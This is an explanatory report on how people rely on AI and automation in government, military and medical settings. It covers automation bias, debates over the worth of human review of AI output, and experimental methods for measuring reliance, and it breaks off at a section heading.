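# How People Rely on AI Systems, and What It Means for the Safety of Government Deployments

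## What over-trust and misuse of AI mean, and what safety assurance asks

Governments use AI systems to flag benefit claims, summarise asylum interviews, score reports of child abuse and help operate missile defences. In many of these uses, a person reviews the output or formally takes the decision, and agencies cite that person's role as a reason to think the system is safe. This arrangement is usually called human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system or reviewing its output, with the power to intervene. Research on how well people do this began with autopilots and factory controllers, and much of its vocabulary dates from then.

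Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a fairly typical system for checking benefit advances. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk, and an official reviews the available information on high-scoring requests and approves or declines them. According to the tool's public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official does not see the risk score or learn that a model picked the case. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so a referral alone proves little about the claimant. DWP entered "N/A" under "required training" in the record.

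DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion. By comparison, staff refused only about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million, according to a DWP letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The model was still in use in April 2026, when a DWP spokesperson said that "real people always make the final call" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

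DWP goes further in its fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calling the human decision "the ultimate safeguard". For that to hold, the file has to contain something that separates an honest request from a fraudulent one, and the official needs the time and skill to find it. The official must also be willing to approve requests that arrive under some suspicion, and must approve the right ones. Requests that the model scores as low-risk go through without this review unless they land in the control group or another fraud check stops them, so even a perfect official cannot catch most of the frauds the model misses.

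### Trust and reliance

Reliance is how a person acts on a system's output, whether they follow it, check it, override it, or hand over the task altogether. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and organisational research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a colleague or a machine. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

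That last link is weak. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and it seems just as possible that someone with a long queue would follow a tool they distrust. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to sort people by their general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Judging by this result, a survey that finds staff are sceptical of a new tool is poor evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

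The standard terms for how reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who divided the subject into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, such as following wrong output or delegating a task for which the system is unfit. Disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped. Military researchers soon adopted these terms. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted that operators often both misused and disused automation.

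"Misuse" has since acquired a second meaning, which can cause confusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by building biological weapons. In Parasuraman and Riley's sense, someone who misuses a system means no harm and is often a conscientious employee.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and even a good detector produces many of them when its target is rare. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 are fraudulent, and a tool flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. That makes 90 true flags and 495 false ones, so about 85% of the flags an official sees are mistakes. An official who learns to dismiss flags is responding sensibly to experience, but will also dismiss some that deserved a second look. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the balance between false alarms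 and misses without considering how rare the target is.

The last term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. It means automating a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the person is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be cautious when an inquiry blames an accident on the operator.

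Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and distrust with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

However, calibration on average is not enough. Suppose an official correctly believes that a tool gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and so overrules it in ten out of every 100 cases, chosen at random. On average, nine of those decisions replace a correct answer with a wrong one and one corrects a wrong answer, so accuracy drops from 90% to 82%.

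Lee and See describe two further properties of trust that address this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether that trust is tied to the particular function being used (a summariser may be reliable on dates but poor on motives) and to current conditions. A person whose trust has both properties has some chance of appropriate reliance, which means following correct output and rejecting incorrect output case by case.

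### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias means using automated output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong direction from the machine despite available evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

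The sign matters to the definition. Without it, the driver would still have relied on wrong output, but nobody could have expected the driver to do better, and the map is what would need fixing. The same is true of a reviewer whose file contains nothing that contradicts the machine's output.

Complacency means monitoring a system less after it has worked most of the time. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and wrote in an email that he "got so comfortable" he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use. According to Kahn and colleagues, the test took place in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. McNeill knew the product about as well as any customer could, and he lost only some time. Complacency usually does little harm while the system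 keeps working, so it is hard for people to notice in themselves.

### Three roles for the person

Which of these errors to expect depends on the person's role. The person may make decisions with a system's advice, approve each output before it takes effect, or monitor a system that acts by itself. Agencies tend to call all three "human in the loop", although the roles have little in common.

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. The county condensed hundreds of items of administrative data into this score, and guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The call and the score each provide useful information, but a worker may let the score override what the caller said, or disregard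 the score after it has been wrong a few times. DWP avoids the first mistake by hiding its score, but loses any useful information the score held.

Advice can also take the form of a summary, where the likely error is an omission. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which summarises cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the ministry responded to criticism by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. But a summary can read well even if it omits a material fact from an interview. The caseworker will find the omission only by going back to the interview, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Checks by others appear limited. Open Rights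 Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

Approving each output is a narrower task. Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which cases staff should act on next, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office says IPIC applies business rules and "is not trained", so it may not count as AI, but the reviewer's position is the same. *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for information rights, gives the ministry's account. According to that account, there are no targets for acceptances, staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations, and nothing happens to a case until someone enters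 the action in a separate system.

Campaigners who obtained the training material formed a different impression. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Both accounts can be true, because a manager can sincerely invite rejections while the software requires an extra paragraph for each one. When officials face a backlog, the extra typing will probably influence them more than the invitation. The predictable result is a commission error, in which an official approves a wrong recommendation that a few minutes with the file would have exposed.

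When a person only monitors a system, nothing prompts them to make a decision. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autosteer, the car handles some of the steering, but the human remains the driver throughout. The driver has to notice unprompted that something has gone wrong, and may then have seconds to act. Omission errors and complacency are the natural failures in this role. Kahn and colleagues recount that American road-safety regulators concluded Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Parasuraman and Riley would presumably have classed that as abuse.

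### What safety assurance asks

Safety assurance means establishing good grounds for believing that a system is safe enough to use. It starts from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. With benefit advances, one hazard is that an official refuses an honest claimant who has no other money for food. A claim is a statement about the hazard that could turn out false, such as that officials wrongly refuse fewer than one in a hundred of the honest requests they review. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, including trial results, operating records and analysis of the design. Some of it comes from test and evaluation, the trials an agency uses to decide whether a system is fit to field.

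A safety case ties these together in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting matter because an argument that holds for experienced caseworkers with an hour per file may fail for new recruits with ten minutes, even though the software is identical.

DWP's fairness assessment has a narrower purpose than a safety case, but it shows where such arguments are weak. The department concludes that the model remains reasonable to operate, citing its safeguards ("crucially" the human decision), its statistical results, a median delay of one day for legitimate requests, and evidence that the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk. The last figure is somewhat credible because officials do not know which requests are controls, so simple deference to the model cannot explain the difference.

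DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for the model. DWP also trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If earlier officials shared a mistaken idea of fraud, the model could have learned it, and today's officials could keep confirming it. The same weakness affects the comparison between groups. DWP found that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while officials refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. It took the mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. But officials who refused nearly everything referred to them would also produce equivalent rates. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to establish the truth about a sample of requests independently of the official, or plant cases with known answers.

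Better figures on the model would not close the gap. Suppose a model is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. One reviewer catches 40 of its 50 errors and wrongly overturns 10 correct results, which leaves 20 errors. Another catches 5 and wrongly overturns 50, which leaves 95, nearly twice as many as the model would have made alone. The model's measured accuracy is 95% in both cases, so that figure alone does not show how many errors remain after review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark called ChatBench as experimental evidence that an AI system's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of a person working with it.

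There is much less evidence about the people who use AI than about the models. For *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) searched two research databases for empirical studies of intended users working with AI in fields where failure can kill or seriously injure. The search covered studies published from 2011 to April 2023. Of 481 search results, 13 qualified. These studies most often used subjective measures, such as users' perceptions of the system and how much they trusted it.

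## Four views of the person who reviews an AI system's output

Few studies measure how intended users perform alongside AI, so people who argue about human review draw on older research into automation, on principle, and on whichever experiments they find most convincing. They hold four broad positions. Military policymakers, among others, see a trained reviewer with authority to refuse as a working safeguard. Critics of government algorithms say that much of this review exists in name only. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to judge the person and the AI only as a pair. Some doctors and investors now argue that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI mostly does harm by overruling it.

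### A trained reviewer who can refuse

A person reviewing a model's output may know something that is missing from the data its designers gave it. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, offered the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. No designer can list every such fact in advance. An official may learn one by telephoning a claimant, and a military officer may know that a friendly unit moved an hour ago.

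A person can also answer for a decision, by explaining it to the people it affects and facing discipline if it was careless. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on design in Communications of the ACM, accepts that a machine may be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis, but still recommends a clear hierarchy with the human in charge so that everyone knows who is accountable. Someone who reasons this way won't give up human review just because the machine does better in a trial.

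In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add a moral argument. They distinguish a person who follows a machine without looking at readily accessible evidence against it from one who has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They liken the first case to negligence. In the second, they argue, the person defers to the machine in a way that compromises a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. It seems to follow that an official who defers despite contrary evidence in the file has failed in that duty even if the machine turns out to be right.

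None of this helps unless reviewers know when to refuse, and military policy relies on training to teach them. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It says states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

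*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains why such training might succeed at West Point, the US Army's academy. Every cadet there, including English majors, learns about military technology and decision-making. Cadets will all become officers and can expect to use these systems when lives depend on the result, so they have a strong incentive to learn where the systems fail. In the paper's experiment, cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians did, though the paper notes that it cannot prove the training was the reason. It also notes that a military's standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with senior officers rather than the operator's judgement.

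Lauren Kahn, one of the three, holds a careful version of this view. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. American policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the appropriate level is sometimes low. The Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. Engineers and commanders exercised the important human judgement earlier, when they decided that pilots should leave this task to the computer.

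Kahn thinks militaries may be unusually well placed to manage over-reliance because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. That is plausible, but an agency that lists no required training for its reviewers, such as DWP, can't rely on this argument unless it adopts some of the same preparation.

### Review in name only

The classic doubts about the human reviewer come from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on chemical plants and flight decks. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer's mistakes become a major source of operating problems, and the operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

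The human operator is usually left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

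Bainbridge argues that operators' knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, they sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has to act with much less information about the plant's current state.

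Monitoring is harder than it seems. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

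Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator has "an impossible task", and it would apply even to a reviewer who never got tired. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet wants the operator to check its work. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard for the result.

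The half-hour limit matters more for a driver watching Autopilot than for an official with a steady stream of files to decide. The problem of a checker who is less capable than the system applies to both. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital whose AI detects tumours from patterns of pixels that no clinician can see. The clinician cannot verify the finding by looking at the same image. Bainbridge's argument is weaker where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when a caseworker compares a date in a summary with the interview record.

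Bainbridge wanted to keep the operator. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

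Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, applies this kind of doubt to government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone. Others stress that officials may disregard the output, or require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that the available evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he concludes, the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing their faults.

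A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), illustrates the second flaw. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a commercial risk score whose workings the defence could not examine. The state's Supreme Court let judges keep considering such scores, with written warnings, partly because judges are free to disregard the scores. That freedom justifies using the scores only if judges can tell when to disregard them.

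Green goes further than complaining that reviewers miss errors. He thinks oversight policies give people a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. On his view, a nominal safeguard can be worse than none. Whether it is worse depends on what the agency would have done without it. If a legislature accepts a bad tool because it was promised human review, the promise does harm. If the agency would have bought the tool anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in five may still be better than nobody, as long as that reviewer doesn't also change too many correct results.

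Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and give empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. His scheme allows some decisions to be mainly algorithmic. In February 2025 he was still pointing to practical obstacles to oversight, telling the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

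In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human in a complex system, such as a reviewer, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the person takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later identified systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would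 have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame did not extend to the people who had designed the control room or the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

Operators don't take the blame after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technician could not see the malfunction, and the public heard of it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and when they appear to have been able to act.

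A government reviewer often fits that description. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive tools in child welfare. People will blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a child dies, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Elish's argument thus complicates the claim that a human reviewer provides accountability, because the person held responsible may have had three minutes per file and no say in the design. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when an operator errs under an unreasonable workload, since the fault then lies in how an organisation uses the system.

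### The person and the AI as one system

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Elish explains that, under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The regulator certifies the autopilot as a piece of software, and no certificate covered the handover between the software and the crew, where the trouble on Flight 447 arose.

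Human-factors researchers have concluded that safety depends on the person and the AI system together. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body of more than 3,000 psychologists, engineers and others, sets out this position in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. The society rejects the idea that a reviewer can be relied on as a second, independent check, because people tend to anchor on the AI's recommendation and then look for information with that recommendation in mind. An error by the AI can therefore lead the reviewer into error as well.

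Suppose an AI misses 10% of dangerous cases, and a person working alone misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of dangerous cases get past both. But if the person misses the danger 70% of the time after seeing the AI pass a case as harmless, 7% get past both, more than three times as many. Testing the AI and the person separately would measure the 10% and the 20% but not the 70%, so it would not reveal the problem.

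HFES therefore wants developers of safety-critical AI to test it in realistic conditions with representative users, including situations where the AI fails. The tests would have to show that operators can detect poor performance and take control in time to avoid an accident, even when distracted or inattentive. The operator and AI together should be at least as safe as manual operation, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. Developers would also have to train users, show that the training works on novices, and repeat it whenever they update the software.

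The society's position on blame follows from its position on testing. Because users often understand little about where an AI will fail, HFES considers it inappropriate to hold them accountable for the AI's performance and wants developers to accept liability. Htin applies similar reasoning to negligence law, but puts more of the duty on the organisation that deploys the system. Under his proposal, an organisation would be negligent if it put a person "in the loop" without using human systems integration, the engineering practice of making sure people can use a system effectively and safely.

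An obvious weakness of this view is that a result for the whole combination holds only for particular users, a particular workload and a particular version of the software, and agencies change all three. An agency that tested experienced caseworkers in the spring might have recruits using a new model by autumn. The society's members also have an interest in promoting this view, since they would do much of the testing it recommends, but the argument about shared errors does not depend on who makes it.

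HFES would allow an AI to work without a human operator after a certification process shows that it is at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired humans in realistic conditions. For systems with an operator, however, HFES compares performance with manual operation. Such a system could pass because the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, even if they do worse than the AI would by itself.

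### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

Meehl's broken leg example comes from a book mostly about the failings of experts. He compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas on questions such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he found, the formula did at least as well. Decades of further comparisons have mostly had the same result. Meehl granted that an expert should overrule the formula for a broken leg. But experts who are free to overrule it tend to find too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones.

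Many professionals went on preferring their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named and partly explained this preference. Participants watched a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's future forecasts or the human's. In some of the experiments, the forecasts concerned how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

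Reviewers may not learn calibrated trust on the job. An official who reviews an AI's output all day keeps seeing its mistakes, and may come to distrust it more than its record justifies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An agency might therefore let reviewers adjust results within narrow limits, which could make them less likely to reject the algorithm while keeping most of its accuracy.

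Other researchers dispute how general the aversion is. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Government reviewers are often experienced and usually weigh a machine's answer against their own, so these exceptions may describe them better than the main result does.

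Simple mathematics also supports narrowing review. Suppose an AI gets a fraction *e* of yes-or-no cases wrong. A reviewer overturns a fraction *c* of its wrong answers, which corrects them, and a fraction *f* of its right answers, which makes them wrong. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

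If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to reduce the number of errors. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors must therefore overturn less than about 5.6% of its right answers in the first case and less than about 0.5% in the second. This means a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who catches only the fatal ones may do more good than harm even if they also overturn many right answers.

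The most prominent current statement of this view is an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. Its authors include Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks, including taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They also argue that autonomous AI will likely be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

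The rest of their argument concerns the reviewer. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they argue that experts are especially prone to reject algorithmic advice and that regular use of AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it. The authors also cite experiments in which working with an AI improved results when the human was better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. They conclude, in a passage quoted by Medical Economics, that humans who stay in the loop to correct a superior AI are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Bainbridge, who also worried about fading skills, proposed investing more in the operator, while these authors propose relying on the operator less.

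The essay, in a copy published by Khosla Ventures, argues against most of organised medicine. The American College of Physicians says AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and the physician Robert Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class", with care from doctors aided by AI as the top tier. The essay rejects both positions. Khosla stands to gain from the spread of autonomous AI, but people without that stake have also raised the possibility that AI alone could do better than doctors using it. The medical researchers Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar listed several studies that found this, as gutsandgrowth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025) reports. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, accepts such results for complex reasoning tasks but cautions that the studies do not reflect the breadth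 or depth of clinical practice.

Applying the argument to government requires a way to know that the AI is the better judge. In medicine, a biopsy or the later course of a disease often shows who was right. A benefits office may have only its officials' own decisions, as DWP does, and it cannot use them to show that the officials are worse judges than the AI.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is factual, starting with which error is more common. Green's charge of false security looks right if reviewers mostly accept wrong output, but Emanuel and his co-authors have the better diagnosis if reviewers mostly reject right output. The answer may be different for soldiers and caseworkers. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong aversion to an AI targeting aid, rather than the automation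 bias many had feared. The severity of each error also matters, since approving a wrong target does far more harm than taking another hour over a right one.

Whether people and AI make better decisions together depends on the comparison. HFES uses the person alone as the baseline, while the *JAMA* essay uses the AI alone. A single experiment could produce the result expected in each case.

Of the four views, the case for the trained reviewer depends most on whether remedies for automation bias work. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defences, argued that training, design and better processes can reduce this bias. If the benefit of training fades within months, or if training makes people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, the military's case for trained reviewers becomes much weaker.

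It is also unclear whether the risk grows with time and with the AI's capability. Bainbridge's reasoning implies that as the system improves and reviewers' skills fade, they will catch a smaller share of its errors. But a better system makes fewer errors, so the total number missed could still fall. It would be worrying if the remaining errors were more serious and nobody was still practised enough to recognise them.

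Finally, the views differ on whether anyone can establish these things before deployment. Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts a tool, and HFES would require a demonstration with real users. Both assume that a trial can reproduce the conditions of the job. Reviewers in a trial usually know that someone is watching, and they may see errors much more often than they would at work. If trials poorly predict how reviewers perform on the job, an agency could not count them as a safeguard when it first uses the system, and would have to limit what the system can do until it had evidence from actual use.

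## How experiments measure reliance on AI

Most laboratory evidence on reliance comes from a procedure that psychologists developed to study how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. To study AI, researchers replace the human advisor with a model, or with something that imitates one, and make sure some of its advice is wrong.

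Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues report a typical experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked them to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant practised on two reviews and then judged 16 more without learning whether their answers were right. For each review, they first answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and answered again. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Everyone received €5.83, plus 12 cents for each correct answer.

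Schemmer and colleagues chose 16 reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The AI was right about 86% of the time, so a random set of 16 would have contained about two wrong verdicts, too few to show much about how someone handles them.

Participants answer alone first so that researchers know what they thought before seeing the AI's verdict. Someone who agrees with a wrong verdict may have given up a right answer or may have been wrong from the start, and the AI did damage only in the first case.

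Researchers can learn more by assigning people at random to different groups. A group that gets no advice shows how well people do without the AI. A group that is told the same advice came from a human expert shows whether people treat a machine differently, and much of the research on algorithm aversion uses this comparison. Schemmer and colleagues showed their control group the AI's verdicts without the highlighted words, so their experiment isolates the effect of the highlighting. It included neither of the other two groups.

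### Other designs

At work, people often see the AI's output before they have formed a view. Researchers can copy this by showing the advice with the question, but then they have no first answer to compare with the final one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to use a control group, which answers without AI, to estimate the missing first answers. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly without AI, and 80% do so when they see correct advice. Of every 100 people, 40 would have been wrong without the advice, and it changed the answers of 20 of them, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This method estimates the rate for a group but doesn't show which individuals deferred.

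Asking for an answer first also has a drawback, because people who have already thought about the case and committed to an answer may not want to back down. A catch rate from this design could therefore be higher than it would be in an office where the advice comes first. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups, which they see as a reason to reconsider that conclusion. The question affects most of the literature, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked for an answer first, while four showed the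 advice straight away (some did both).

Researchers use simulators to study people who monitor automated systems, such as drivers and missile operators. In a simulator, they can make the system fail at a chosen moment, time the person's reaction, and stage failures that would be too dangerous in real life. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes US Army research with 114 soldiers at events ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. The team built a virtual battlefield that included mistakes operators and machines had made in earlier exercises, and used it to measure soldiers' performance and reliance.

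The live events were more realistic but much harder to control. One ended when all three drones broke, and a robot malfunctioned before two of its six operators could finish a round of practice. In a simulator, every soldier can face the same failure, but they all know nobody will get hurt.

An agency can also run a field trial, giving randomly chosen officials access to a tool and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues without it. The difference between the groups is the effect of access in real work, whether or not officials use the tool. However, the agency can learn little from this difference about how officials treat wrong outputs. If accuracy rises by two percentage points, officials may have followed a good tool blindly or caught half the errors of a mediocre one. To tell which happened, the agency would need to log the tool's recommendations and determine the correct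 answer in a sample of cases. Officials with access may also pass on what they learn to colleagues without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

Finally, an agency can plant errors in live work. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. In an office, a supervisor could alter some of the AI's outputs, record which ones the reviewers correct, and restore the originals before the errors affect anyone. The reviewers have their usual workload and don't know which outputs were altered, so the share of errors they catch should be more realistic than a laboratory result.

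A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that the supervisor thought to plant. If these are more obvious than real errors, the test overstates how well reviewers catch mistakes. Planting many errors could also make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Planted errors don't measure how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, so the agency also has to check some of the corrections reviewers make to other outputs.

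### One reviewer, several scores

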